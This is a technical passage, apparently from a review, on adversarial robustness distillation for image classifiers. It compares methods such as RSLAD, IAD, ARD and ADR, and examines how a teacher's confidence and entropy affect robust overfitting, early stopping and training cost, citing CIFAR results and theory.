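Zi, Zhao and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting Adversarial Robustness Distillation*, removed the true class altogether. Their method, robust soft label adversarial distillation (RSLAD), has the loss

$$(1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{KL}\big(S(x),\,T(x)\big) + \alpha\,\mathrm{KL}\big(S(x+\delta),\,T(x)\big),$$

and its attack chooses $\delta$ to maximize $\mathrm{KL}(S(x+\delta),T(x))$. The paper's main equation has $S(x)$ in the attack's objective, but that must be a misprint, because the perturbation would then have no effect.

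Introspective adversarial distillation (IAD) also uses the student's own output as a target. Zhu, Yao and colleagues (2021), in *Reliable Adversarial Distillation with Unreliable Teachers*, noticed that the teacher misclassified more and more of the student's attacked images as training went on. They added a penalty like the one in TRADES to ARD's loss:

$$\mathrm{KL}\big(S(x+\delta),\,T(x)\big) + \gamma\,\mathrm{KL}\big(S(x+\delta),\,S(x)\big), \qquad \gamma = 1 - T_y(x+\delta)^{0.1}.$$

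Here $T_y(x+\delta)$ is the teacher's probability for the true class of the attacked image. If it is 50%, $\gamma$ is only 0.07, and even at 1% it is 0.37, so the teacher always has more weight than the student. ResNet-18 students on CIFAR-10 trained with $\gamma=0$ for the first 60 of 200 epochs, because an untrained student's predictions are unreliable. Zi and colleagues describe a version of IAD that also reduces the teacher's weight as $\gamma$ grows. When Zhu and colleagues tried this, accuracy under PGD-20 fell from 52.14% to 51.77%.

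### One image with a hard and a soft label

Suppose the teacher's output for a photograph of a cat is 70% cat, 20% dog and 10% for the other classes combined. The table shows the loss for three possible student outputs on the attacked version of that photograph.

| Student's output (cat, dog, other) | Loss with hard label "cat" | Loss with the teacher's soft label |
|---|---|---|
| 50%, 40%, 10% | 0.69 | 0.10 |
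| 70%, 20%, 10% | 0.36 | 0.00 |
| 90%, 6%, 4% | 0.11 | 0.16 |

Moving from the first output to the second lowers both losses. Beyond that, more certainty lowers only the hard-label loss. If the attack has left little evidence of a cat in the photograph, the network may have to memorize details of that image to become more certain. The extra certainty raises the soft-label loss, so training on soft labels does less to encourage memorization.

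*Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* proves a version of this argument for a two-layer network with two classes. If the student gives the true class a probability $p$ and the teacher gives it $q$, the gradient of the loss with respect to the student's score is $p-q$. Some training images have robust features that a small student cannot represent, so at first $p$ is about 0.5 on them. A hard label ($q=1$) gives a gradient of $-0.5$, which persists until the student fits the image by memorizing its noise. If the teacher also gives the true class a probability of 0.5, the gradient is zero. The proof shows that a student trained with this teacher still has not memorized the noise long after a student trained on hard labels would have.

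Training with a confident teacher is like training on hard labels. Across five distillation methods, robust accuracy fell late in training by an average of 0.5 points with an uncertain teacher and 7.2 points with a confident one.

Softening the labels is not enough by itself. Zi and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 with the RSLAD loss and three kinds of soft label. With label smoothing, accuracy under AutoAttack fell from 47.88% at the best checkpoint to 43.92% at the last. With a non-robust teacher, it was low at both checkpoints, at 42.87% and 42.08%. With a robust teacher, it barely changed, from 51.49% to 51.32%. Label smoothing softens the labels of clear and ambiguous photographs equally, and the non-robust teacher puts nearly all its probability on the true class.

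### Best and last checkpoints of the students

Zi and colleagues trained two students on CIFAR-10: ResNet-18, with about 11 million weights, and MobileNetV2, a network for phones with about 2.3 million. The teacher, a 34-layer Wide ResNet trained with TRADES, had 53.08% accuracy under AutoAttack. Plain PGD training and TRADES ran for 100 epochs, ARD and IAD for 200, and RSLAD for 300.

| Student | Method | Clean, best (%) | Clean, last (%) | AutoAttack, best (%) | AutoAttack, last (%) |
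|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | Plain PGD training | 83.38 | 84.44 | 45.83 | 43.64 |
| ResNet-18 | TRADES | 81.93 | 82.20 | 49.23 | 49.27 |
| ResNet-18 | ARD | 83.93 | 84.23 | 49.19 | 48.90 |
| ResNet-18 | IAD | 83.24 | 83.90 | 49.10 | 48.48 |
| ResNet-18 | RSLAD | 83.38 | 83.33 | 51.49 | 51.32 |
| MobileNetV2 | Plain PGD training | 82.48 | 82.89 | 46.32 | 45.92 |
| MobileNetV2 | TRADES | 80.57 | 80.57 | 47.17 | 47.17 |
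| MobileNetV2 | ARD | 83.20 | 83.42 | 48.34 | 48.01 |
| MobileNetV2 | IAD | 81.91 | 83.49 | 48.40 | 46.98 |
| MobileNetV2 | RSLAD | 83.40 | 83.11 | 50.17 | 49.90 |

On ResNet-18, robust accuracy fell by 2.2 points from the best checkpoint to the last with plain PGD training, but by only 0.2 with RSLAD. Clean accuracy also stayed level with RSLAD, so its two checkpoints are practically interchangeable.

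The MobileNetV2 results are weaker evidence that soft labels prevent robust overfitting. Plain PGD training lost only 0.4 points, probably because such a small network cannot memorize much, and IAD lost more. RSLAD still raised the best robust accuracy by almost four points, so a teacher can help a student that hardly overfits.

On CIFAR-100, with a larger teacher, RSLAD's accuracy under AutoAttack fell from 26.70% at the best checkpoint to 26.34% at the last on ResNet-18, and rose from 26.12% to 26.31% on MobileNetV2. ARD lost 0.9 points on ResNet-18 and 1.2 on MobileNetV2, and IAD lost 0.3 and 2.0, so keeping the best checkpoint is still worthwhile with ARD and IAD.

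### Training the baselines for 300 epochs

RSLAD trained for more epochs than the other methods, which could explain its lead. Zi and colleagues therefore retrained the ResNet-18 baselines for 300 epochs. The table compares robust accuracy under AutoAttack.

| Method | Usual epochs | Best, usual (%) | Last, usual (%) | Best, 300 epochs (%) | Last, 300 epochs (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain PGD training | 100 | 45.83 | 43.64 | 44.73 | 40.99 |
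| TRADES | 100 | 49.23 | 49.27 | 49.50 | 47.59 |
| ARD | 200 | 49.19 | 48.90 | 49.70 | 48.72 |
| IAD | 200 | 49.10 | 48.48 | 49.54 | 48.60 |
| RSLAD | 300 | | | 51.49 | 51.32 |

Longer training slightly improved the best checkpoint for TRADES, ARD and IAD. It made the last checkpoint worse for TRADES and ARD and improved it by a negligible 0.1 points for IAD. With plain PGD training, both checkpoints got worse.

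When all methods trained for the same number of epochs, robust accuracy fell late in training by 3.7 points for plain PGD training, 1.9 for TRADES, about 1 for ARD and IAD, and 0.2 for RSLAD. This is better evidence that soft labels reduce the drop than the earlier table, where the number of epochs differed between methods.

RSLAD also kept a 1.8-point lead over ARD at the best checkpoint, and most of that gain required changing both the attack and the training loss. Replacing only ARD's attack with RSLAD's raised its accuracy from 49.70% to 50.35%, and replacing only its training loss raised it to 49.94%.

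### What this implies for shorter student runs

Training the student for 300 epochs instead of 200 gained 0.5 points for ARD and 0.4 for IAD and took 50% more computation. Even these gains are uncertain. When *Annealing Self-Distillation Rectification Improves Adversarial Training* repeated plain PGD training five times on a ResNet-18, robust accuracy under a 100-step PGD attack had a standard deviation of 0.18 points. With that much variation, the difference between two single runs would have a standard deviation of about 0.25 points. For ARD and IAD at least, cutting the run to 200 epochs therefore probably loses no more than half a point.

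These results don't show that 100 or 50 epochs would be enough. A direct test would train the same student from the same teacher for several lengths, with the learning-rate decays adjusted to each length. The comparison by Zi and colleagues stops at 200 epochs for distillation and has no shorter run of RSLAD. Zhu and colleagues trained ARD and IAD students for 100 epochs on Tiny-ImageNet, but had no longer run to compare. In plain adversarial training, Gowal and colleagues lost 0.9 points when they cut training from 200 epochs to 100. A student might lose less because its targets carry more information per image, or lose more because it gains less from avoiding robust overfitting.

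In an RSLAD run, the learning rate first drops at epoch 215 of 300, so a stopping rule that starts counting after that drop can skip at most 85 epochs, or 28% of the run. If its patience is short, it could also miss gains from the later drops at epochs 260 and 285. The small gap between the best and last checkpoints does not show how long the patience should be, because the best checkpoint could have come just after the first drop or near the end. Skipping more epochs would require an earlier first drop.

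### Fewer attack steps

Goldblum and colleagues kept 200 weight updates per image but reduced the computation each one required. They distilled a Wide ResNet trained with TRADES into a MobileNetV2. The table shows the number of forward-backward passes through the student per weight update.

| Training | Passes per update | Clean (%) | PGD-20 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARD, 10 attack steps | 11 | 82.63 | 50.42 |
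| ARD, 6 attack steps | 7 | 83.38 | 48.35 |
| ARD, 4 attack steps | 5 | 84.28 | 46.49 |
| Fast-ARD, 4 repeats | 1 | 83.51 | 37.07 |
| Fast-ARD, 8 repeats | 1 | 76.38 | 36.85 |
| Distillation on clean images | 1 | 85.60 | 21.69 |
| Plain PGD training, 10 steps | 11 | 80.50 | 46.90 |

With four attack steps, ARD nearly matches the robustness of plain ten-step training with less than half as many passes, and its clean accuracy is almost four points higher. Four-step ARD loses 3.9 points of robust accuracy compared with ten-step ARD, far more than ARD lost in the ResNet-18 experiment by training for 200 epochs instead of 300. Someone who wants more clean accuracy may still prefer fewer steps. Giving the true label a weight of 5% in the loss has nearly the same effect (84.70% clean and 46.28% robust accuracy) but saves no time. All these robust accuracies were measured with PGD-20, which can overestimate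 the robustness of networks trained against weak attacks.

Fast-ARD applies "free" adversarial training to distillation. It cut training time from 41 hours to about 5. With each batch repeated four times, it was 14 points more robust than free training without a teacher, but 13 points less robust than full ARD. It makes fewer passes through the dataset, but each pass repeats every batch, so it does not test a shorter schedule either.

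### Self-distillation without a separate teacher

Annealing self-distillation rectification (ADR) avoids the need for a teacher by taking soft labels from a running average of the student's own weights. This averaged copy gives probabilities $P_t(x)$, which ADR mixes with the one-hot label $y$:

$$P(x) = \lambda_x P_t(x) + (1-\lambda_x)\,y.$$

The weight $\lambda_x$ is based on a common value, which rises from 0.7 to 0.95 during CIFAR-10 training as the copy becomes more reliable. If the copy assigns a higher probability to a wrong class than to the true one, ADR subtracts the difference from the common value. Suppose the common value is 0.9 and the copy gives a photograph of a cat 50% for dog and 30% for cat. Then $\lambda_x = 0.9 - 0.2 = 0.7$, and the target becomes 51% cat and 35% dog. The true class always has the highest probability in the target. The temperature also falls from 2.5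 to 2 during training, so the labels are softer at the start.

These are the results for a ResNet-18 after 200 epochs on CIFAR-10:

| Method | Clean, best (%) | Clean, last (%) | AutoAttack, best (%) | AutoAttack, last (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain PGD training | 82.52 | 83.77 | 48.81 | 43.19 |
| With ADR | 82.41 | 85.08 | 50.38 | 47.18 |
| TRADES | 82.95 | 82.42 | 50.10 | 48.17 |
| TRADES with ADR | 83.40 | 83.76 | 51.02 | 50.40 |

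ADR prevented less than half of the late drop in robust accuracy under plain PGD training, so PGD training with ADR still needs early stopping. TRADES with ADR came within half a point of RSLAD's best checkpoint, although the two studies used different weight decay. ADR adds only one forward pass per batch, through the averaged copy of the model, which lengthened an epoch from 81 to 83 seconds.

The paper also presents ADR as better than distillation on CIFAR-100, with 28.50% accuracy under AutoAttack compared with 26.70% for RSLAD. However, the 28.50% result also used adversarial weight perturbation during training and the averaged copy of the model for evaluation. ADR alone reached 26.87%, practically the same as RSLAD.

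### The cost of the teacher

The ADR paper reports timings that can be used to estimate the total time distillation takes. On a single GPU, an epoch of PGD-10 training on CIFAR-10 took 81 seconds for ResNet-18 and 575 seconds for a 34-layer Wide ResNet, the kind of teacher that Zi and colleagues used. An extra forward pass through the Wide ResNet added 35 seconds per epoch on CIFAR-10 and 12 seconds on CIFAR-100, although the images in both datasets are the same size. Running such a teacher on every batch would therefore lengthen a ResNet-18 student's epoch by roughly 15% to 43%.

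| Training | Estimated hours |
|---|---|
| Plain PGD training of ResNet-18, 200 epochs | 4.5 |
| The same with ADR | 4.6 |
| ARD with an existing teacher, 200 epochs | 5.2 to 6.4 |
| ARD with an existing teacher, 300 epochs | 7.8 to 9.7 |
| New teacher for 200 epochs, then ARD for 200 | 37 to 38 |
| New teacher halted at epoch 112, then ARD for 200 | 23 to 24 |

Stopping the teacher's training at epoch 112 saves 14 hours, while halving the student's 200 epochs would save about three. Stopping the teacher early may also help the student, since *On the benefits of knowledge distillation for adversarial robustness* (2022) found that an early-stopped teacher made students more robust, though less accurate on clean images.

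If a teacher already exists, its forward passes account for most of the extra computation. Zhu and colleagues measured 182 seconds per epoch for IAD and 156 for ARD. ARD and RSLAD need the teacher's output only on clean images, so, as Goldblum and colleagues point out, one can compute and store it in advance. Clean outputs also work better, since RSLAD's accuracy under AutoAttack fell from 51.49% to 49.79% when Zi and colleagues used the teacher's output on attacked images throughout. Stored outputs are not enough for IAD, because its weight $\gamma$ depends on the teacher's output on each newly attacked image.

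Storing the teacher's outputs is less useful for a single student when training uses random cropping and mirroring. If crops can shift an image by up to four pixels in each direction, every image has $9 \times 9 \times 2 = 162$ versions. Computing outputs for all of them takes 162 passes through the training set, close to the 200 in a normal run. Storage saves more computation when several students learn from the same teacher, which also spreads the computation used to train the teacher across them.

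In *ProARD*, Mousavi, Mousavi and Daneshtalab (2025) trained one large network that contains many smaller students with shared weights. The large network trained for 300 epochs, followed by three 120-epoch stages that introduced students of different widths, depths and internal layer sizes. For 50 devices, they report a 60-fold saving in processor hours over RSLAD. Counting only epochs, the saving is about 23-fold, because training 50 separate students for 300 epochs each takes 15,000 epochs, while ProARD takes 660. A student from their ResNet family reached 54.2% accuracy under PGD-20, and a similar network trained separately with RSLAD reached 52.6%. The students inherit weights from a network that has already trained for 300 epochs, so the 120-epoch stages do not show how short a student's training from scratch could be.

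## Distillation experiments: which teacher, and from which epoch

How much robustness a student loses late in training depends mainly on its teacher. The most robust teacher is often a poor choice, because it can assign very high confidence to training images that a smaller network cannot learn. A checkpoint from the end of the teacher's training can cause the same problem. With a badly chosen teacher, the student overfits heavily, and early stopping recovers only about half of the lost robustness.

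### The teacher's own stopping point

Seguin, Ndirango and colleagues (*Understanding the Logit Distributions of Adversarially-Trained Deep Neural Networks*, 2021) trained a ResNet-18 adversarially on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs and used its checkpoints as teachers for new ResNet-18 students. The students trained only on clean images and learned to match the teacher's class scores rather than its probabilities, so any robustness they had came from the teacher's outputs.

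Under the first two attacks in AutoAttack, the student's robust accuracy was nearly 40% with a teacher from epoch 20 and 0% with one from epoch 200, even though the later teacher was still robust itself.

The likely reason is that the teacher becomes overconfident on training images. The gap between its highest and second-highest class scores is small at first, but after epoch 100 it grows until it resembles that of an ordinary, non-robust network. The gap stays small on test images, but the student learns only from the teacher's outputs on training images.

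The teacher's mistakes also helped the student. A teacher from epoch 40 misclassified about a fifth of the training images. When Seguin and colleagues kept only its top score for each image and shuffled the rest, the student still had 13.3% robust accuracy. When they also corrected the mistakes, robust accuracy fell to 0.1%. A wrong answer such as "dog" for a cat shows the student which classes look alike, and a teacher that has memorized its training set gives few such answers.

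These epoch numbers do not carry over to the usual distillation methods, which attack the student's images during training. They also depend on the loss. With a teacher from epoch 100, copying class scores gave 25 points more robust accuracy than copying probabilities. The epoch-40 teacher's student reached only 30.4%, compared with 41.5% for the teacher, so the method is more useful for studying teachers than for producing models.

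*Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* reports a similar test with ARD, which does attack the student's images. The two teachers came from one 200-epoch run of PGD training on a ResNet-18: the checkpoint with the highest robust test accuracy, typically from epoch 100 to 120, and the last checkpoint. New ResNet-18 students overfitted less with the best checkpoint as teacher than with the last. The teachers differed only in their epoch, so when a teacher itself overfits, stopping its training near peak robust accuracy saves computation and also helps the student.

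### Stronger teachers, weaker students

Many people download a teacher instead of training one, and the obvious choice is the most robust network available. Lee and Chung (2025), in *Sample-wise Adaptive Weighting for Transfer Consistency in Adversarial Distillation*, tested this choice with 15 public networks from RobustBench. They distilled each into a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs, using six methods. The table shows the RSLAD results for four of the teachers, all Wide ResNets. Accuracies are under AutoAttack, and the last column shows how far the student's accuracy under PGD-20 fell from its peak.

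| Teacher's layers and width | Teacher (%) | Student (%) | Student's fall (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 94, width 16 | 73.71 | 44.07 | 5.44 |
| 70, width 16 | 64.20 | 50.94 | 0.20 |
| 28, width 10 | 63.38 | 41.08 | 7.01 |
| 34, width 10 | 56.94 | 52.21 | 0.15 |

The strongest teacher is Bartoldson and colleagues' best model. Its student was eight points less robust than the student of the weakest teacher in the table, and less robust than a ResNet-18 trained with TRADES and no teacher (46.46%). For five of the 15 teachers, the students' average over the six methods was worse than the TRADES model's result.

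Much of this damage happens after the peak. The student accuracies appear to come from the last checkpoint, since plain PGD training scored only 40.85% in the same tests. Adding each student's drop after its peak back to its final accuracy gives peaks of roughly 49.5% with the strongest teacher and 52.4% with the weakest, a gap of three points instead of eight. This is only an estimate because it combines results from two attacks, but it suggests that early stopping would have prevented most of the loss in robustness.

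Zi and colleagues had noticed that larger teachers help only up to a point and attributed this to the size gap between teacher and student, but size cannot be the whole explanation. Four of the 15 teachers had the same architecture, with 28 layers and a width factor of 10, yet their students' averages ranged from 41.8% to 48.5%. One teacher was a ResNet-18 like the student, and its students averaged 45.4%, five points less than those of a teacher with 16 times as many weights.

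### Confident and uncertain teachers

The useful teachers were less certain of their answers. Lee and Chung measured this by the entropy of the teacher's probabilities,

$$H(p) = -\sum_c p_c \ln p_c,$$

which is zero when one class has all the probability and 2.30 when ten classes share it equally. On images that an attack had altered to fool the student, the two poor teachers in the table had much lower entropy than the two good ones.

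Uncertain labels are usually still correct. The teachers that Lee and Chung checked put the true class first more than 94% of the time, even on the fifth of attacked training images with the highest entropy. Correcting the remaining mistakes made almost no difference to the student.

To change a teacher's confidence without changing the teacher, Lee and Chung mixed the true label $y$ into the outputs of the 70-layer network in the table:

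$$(1-a)\,T(x) + a\,y.$$

They then measured how much students' outputs under attack varied when the students trained on different halves of the dataset. This variation rose steadily with $a$, and students whose outputs varied more also overfitted more. A network that memorizes its training images should depend heavily on which images it was given. The experiment is good evidence that confidence itself does harm because, unlike comparisons between different teachers, it doesn't also vary the teacher's architecture and training data.

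### Transferable adversarial examples

Lee and Chung trace the problem to images on which the student and the teacher are vulnerable in different ways. Let $\delta_S$ be a perturbation that attacks the student and $\delta_T$ one that attacks the teacher. The student's adversarial example is transferable if

$$\mathrm{KL}\big(T(x),\,T(x+\delta_S)\big) \;\ge\; \mathrm{KL}\big(T(x+\delta_T),\,T(x+\delta_S)\big),$$

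where KL is the same divergence as in the distillation losses. In other words, the attack on the student must move the teacher's output closer to what an attack on the teacher would produce than to its output on the clean image. Suppose a teacher gives "cat" 90% on a clean photograph and 50% when attacked directly. If the student's adversarial example lowers "cat" to 60%, it is transferable. If the teacher still gives 85%, it is not.

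For the weakest teacher in the table, 98% of the student's adversarial examples were transferable, compared with 20% for the strongest and 15% for the 28-layer teacher. When an example is not transferable, the teacher relies on evidence that the attack left intact but the student cannot use. The student is still trained to match the teacher's confident prediction, and may do so by memorizing the image.

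Lee and Chung tested this with the strongest teacher. After 90 epochs on all 50,000 images, they continued training on either the 4,839 images with transferable examples or the other 45,161. Only the larger set led to pronounced robust overfitting, although small training sets normally make overfitting worse. Final accuracy under AutoAttack was 44.00% with the small set, 43.05% with the large one and 44.42% with all the images.

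Training on a tenth of the images after epoch 90 shortens the run to the equivalent of about 101 full epochs but loses 0.4 points. Stopping the normal run just after the first decay would save nearly as much training and would probably also give a more robust student, since this student loses more than five points after its peak.

Lee and Chung's remedy keeps every image but multiplies its loss by the entropy of the teacher's output on the attacked version, so confident labels count for less. With the strongest teacher, the student's drop from its peak accuracy shrank from 5.44 points to 0.93, and its accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 44.42% to 50.34%. Part of the gain comes from averaging the student's weights, which their method also does. With the 28-layer teacher, averaging alone raised the best existing method from 44.76% to 48.18%, and the full method reached 50.35%.

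### Robustly unlearnable images

A low share of transferable examples is a symptom of a poor match between student and teacher. *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation*, a later paper by the same two researchers, looks for the cause in a particular group of training images. They trained 60 ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10, with ten random starting points for each of six setups: PGD training, TRADES, and ARD with each of four teachers. They took each network's checkpoint with the highest robust test accuracy and attacked it with PGD-10 on all the training images. They called an image robustly unlearnable if all 60 networks misclassified it under attack, and learnable if all 60 classified it correctly.

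By this definition, 5,217 images were unlearnable and 21,899 were learnable. The remaining 22,884, nearly half the dataset, were neither. The number of unlearnable images depends on the network and was 8,979 for MobileNetV2 but only 1,697 for a 28-layer Wide ResNet. It also depends on the perturbation limit, and for ResNet-18 it rose from 38 at 2/255 to 642 at 4/255 and 7,865 at 10/255. Robust overfitting is likewise slight at 2/255 and much worse at 8/255.

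"Unlearnable" is a slightly misleading name, because a network can still memorize these images. When their labels were shuffled in the paper's experiment, a ResNet-18 with PGD training reached nearly 100% robust training accuracy on them, and its robust test accuracy followed almost the same curve as with the correct labels. Shuffling the labels of equally many learnable images seriously reduced robust test accuracy. This network therefore seems to learn almost nothing from the correct labels of unlearnable images that helps on new images.

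### Two theorems about memorized noise

The paper explains the role of these images with a two-layer network and two classes, $y=+1$ and $y=-1$. As in the model of Li and Li, one patch of each image contains a signal and the others contain random noise. The signal is $\alpha y u$ in a learnable image and $\alpha y v$ in an unlearnable one, where $u$ and $v$ are perpendicular directions and $\alpha$ is the signal strength. The student's weights must stay perpendicular to $v$, so it cannot detect the signal in unlearnable images. The attack weakens the signal but leaves most of it.

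Both teachers recognize $u$, but only the confident teacher can detect $v$. On unlearnable images, it uses $v$ to give the true class a probability of almost 100%, while the uncertain teacher gives each class 50%.

Let $U$ be the set of unlearnable training images and $R$ the student's robust error on new learnable images. The student's response to noise patch $\xi_{ij}$ of image $i$ is $\langle w_r,\xi_{ij}\rangle$, where $w_r$ is one of its weight vectors. For plain adversarial training, the first theorem states that, with high probability,

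$$\begin{aligned}
|U|=0:&\quad \max_{i,j,r}|\langle w_r,\xi_{ij}\rangle| \le \tilde O(\sigma_0\sigma_n\sqrt d), && R\le o(1),\\
C\le|U|\le \tfrac{\log d}{C}:&\quad \max_{i\in U,\,j,\,r} y_i\langle w_r,\xi_{ij}\rangle \ge \tilde\Omega(1), && R\ge \tfrac12-o(1).
\end{aligned}$$

Here $d$ is the number of values in a patch, $\sigma_n$ is the strength of the noise, $\sigma_0$ is the size of the initial weights and $C$ is a large constant. The tildes hide logarithmic factors, and $o(1)$ shrinks to zero. Without unlearnable images, the student's response to noise stays near its small initial size and the student becomes robust. With even a few unlearnable images, the student memorizes the noise in at least one of them, and an attacker can defeat it on about half of new images.

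The second theorem covers distillation when the training set contains unlearnable images:

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{uncertain teacher:}&\quad \max_{i,j,r}|\langle w_r,\xi_{ij}\rangle| \le \tilde O(\sigma_0\sigma_n\sqrt d), && R\le o(1),\\
\text{confident teacher:}&\quad \max_{i\in U,\,j,\,r} y_i\langle w_r,\xi_{ij}\rangle \ge \tilde\Omega(1), && R\ge \tfrac12-o(1).
\end{aligned}$$

The student learns $u$ in every case, so it fails because of what it learns afterwards. The argument runs as follows:

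1. After about $T_0 = 1/(\eta\alpha^3\sigma_0)$ steps at learning rate $\eta$, the student has learned $u$. It classifies the learnable images correctly, and they produce little further gradient.
2. On an unlearnable image the student still gives the true class a probability $p_i$ of about 0.5. If the teacher gives it $q_i$, each step changes the amount of noise patch $\xi_{ij}$ stored in $w_r$ by
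$$\frac{3\eta}{N}\,(q_i-p_i)\,\langle w_r,\xi_{ij}\rangle^2,$$
where $N$ is the number of training images.
3. With a hard label or a confident teacher, $q_i$ is about 1. Every change then has the same sign, and the changes get larger as the response grows. After about $T_1 = N/(\eta\sigma_0\sigma_n^3 d^{3/2})$ steps, the student has memorized the noise in an unlearnable image.
4. An attacker can now add a faint version of that noise to a new image. Each value changes only slightly, but over many values the effect outweighs the signal $u$.

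With an uncertain teacher, the change in step 2 is close to zero, and it reverses if the student starts to memorize the image and $p_i$ rises above 0.5. The proof covers this case up to a time far beyond $T_1$.

The ratio $T_1/T_0$ has the same form as in Li and Li's analysis, so there is again a window for early stopping. But here most of the signal remains after the attack, so a student stopped inside the window should be robust. The model gives a reason why robust accuracy would peak and then fall, and why stopping time would matter less with an uncertain teacher.

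### Limits of the two-layer model

CIFAR-10 is far from meeting the proof's conditions. The dimension $d$ must be larger than the square of the number of training images, which is 2.5 billion for 50,000 images, but a CIFAR-10 image has only 3,072 values. The number of unlearnable images can be at most a fraction of $\log d$, which would be a handful rather than 5,217. The paper's simulation, with 200 images and 100 dimensions, was also far from meeting the first condition but still showed the predicted pattern, so the mechanism may not need such extreme settings.

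The assumption that the student can never detect $v$ is harder to relax. In a real network, a feature may be difficult but not impossible to learn, and more training or a lower learning rate might help. Like Li and Li's model, this one gives learning-rate decay no role. Its uncertain teacher also cannot detect $v$, whereas real uncertain teachers usually predict the correct class but give it only moderate probability.

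### Varying the share of unlearnable images

The paper also tested the theory on real images by replacing up to 20% of a training set of learnable CIFAR-10 images with unlearnable ones. With PGD training or a confident teacher, replacing more images lowered robust test accuracy and widened the gap between training and test accuracy. With an uncertain teacher, robust test accuracy stayed stable even at 20%, and robust training accuracy stayed below 100%, as expected if the student leaves some images unlearned. Having fewer learnable images cannot explain the decline, because all three methods had the same replacements.

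This shows that unlearnable images can cause robust overfitting. The paper calls them the main cause, but the test doesn't establish that, because the training sets left out the 22,884 images in neither group. Some of those 22,884 images probably contribute too, perhaps because a network can learn them robustly from some starting points and only memorize them from others. Experiments by Liu and colleagues and by Yu and colleagues also suggest that leaving out the hardest images does not prevent robust overfitting.

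### Five methods with two teachers

The choice of teacher mattered more than the choice of distillation method. *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* compared a confident teacher, which had 66.10% accuracy under AutoAttack, with an uncertain one, which had 57.71%. On unlearnable images, the confident teacher's average entropy was 0.059 and the uncertain teacher's was 1.882. A teacher would have an entropy of 0.059 if it gave one class a probability of about 99.3% and divided the rest equally among the other nine, and 1.882 if it gave that class about 45%.

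Of the five methods, AdaAD and IGDM are newer than ARD, IAD and RSLAD. AdaAD uses the teacher's output on the attacked image in both the attack and the training loss. IGDM also makes the student match how the teacher's output changes under a perturbation. The table gives the ResNet-18 student's final accuracy under AutoAttack and how far its robust accuracy fell from its peak.

| Method | Confident teacher: final (%) | Fall (points) | Uncertain teacher: final (%) | Fall (points) |
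|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARD | 40.07 | 8.04 | 49.62 | 0.40 |
| IAD | 40.49 | 7.62 | 48.66 | 0.71 |
| RSLAD | 38.40 | 7.42 | 49.86 | 0.31 |
| AdaAD | 40.51 | 8.03 | 52.08 | 0.50 |
| IGDM | 43.91 | 5.06 | 52.73 | 0.71 |
| Average | 40.68 | 7.23 | 50.59 | 0.53 |

Clean accuracy was similar, averaging 84.3% with the confident teacher and 85.1% with the uncertain one, so the uncertain teacher improved robustness without lowering accuracy on clean images.

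Early stopping would narrow the gap between the teachers' students but not close it. Under PGD-20, students with a confident teacher finished at an average accuracy of 42.5% and the other students at 55.0%, a gap of 12.5 points. Adding back the accuracy each group lost after its peak gives peaks of about 49.7% and 55.5%, which are still 5.8 points apart. So a confident teacher also lowers the student's accuracy before the late decline begins, and replacing that teacher is better than stopping its student at peak accuracy.

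With an uncertain teacher, the reason to stop early is to save time. Lee and Chung used the same 200-epoch schedule, with its first decay at epoch 100, and report that students typically peaked around epochs 100 to 110. Stopping soon afterwards would therefore lose little or no robustness.

### Choosing a teacher by its entropy

The paper uses its explanation to derive a test for choosing a teacher before distillation. The test starts by training a network of the student's architecture with PGD and saving it at its peak. The training images that this network misclassifies under PGD-10 stand in for the unlearnable set. Each candidate teacher then classifies the attacked versions of these images, and the one whose predictions have the highest average entropy should be the best choice.

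Across 19 public networks, this entropy correlated with the student's final robust accuracy, with a coefficient above 0.9. Neither the teacher's clean accuracy nor its robust accuracy predicted the student's result. The test needs one adversarial training run, which can stop at its peak, and a quick pass through each candidate. Distilling from all 19 would take about nine days on one GPU, at the speed Lee and Chung measured for ARD.

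High entropy cannot be enough by itself, since a teacher that gave every class 10% would score highest and teach nothing. The criterion works on this list because all the candidates were more robust than the student could become through PGD training or TRADES. It also depends on the perturbation limit:

| Teacher's entropy | Student at 2/255 (%) | Student at 4/255 (%) | Student at 8/255 (%) | Student at 10/255 (%) |
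|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.906 | 80.18 | 72.03 | 55.47 | 48.11 |
| 1.582 | 81.42 | 71.13 | 53.48 | 44.46 |
| 0.872 | 79.89 | 66.70 | 44.39 | 37.27 |
| 0.198 | 79.46 | 65.47 | 41.85 | 35.31 |

Each row is one teacher, and the percentages are its students' robust accuracies. At perturbation limits of 4/255 and above, the teachers rank in order of entropy. At 2/255 the top two swap places and the whole range is only two percentage points, probably because almost no images are unlearnable at that limit.

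Entropy is a less precise guide to transferability for individual images. In Lee and Chung's test, ranking by entropy placed a transferable image above a non-transferable one 77% of the time, where chance would give 50%. They count an example as transferable if its transferability score is at least zero, and they derived a lower bound on that score, $H\big(T(x+\delta_S)\big)+\ln m$, where $m$ is the teacher's smallest class probability when attacked directly. They acknowledge that the bound is of little use for confident teachers. It can never be positive for any teacher, because with ten classes $H$ is at most 2.30 and $\ln m$ is at most −2.30, so the case for entropy rests on the experiments.

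The criterion might also help to choose among checkpoints of a single teacher. A teacher that overfits grows more confident about its training images after its robust accuracy peaks, so stopping there helps. But when Wang, Pang and colleagues trained networks on millions of generated images, robust accuracy kept rising almost to the end. Several of the strongest public teachers were trained this way, and choosing their most robust checkpoint would not avoid overconfidence. An earlier checkpoint might be a better teacher despite being less robust, and comparing the two would be a useful experiment.
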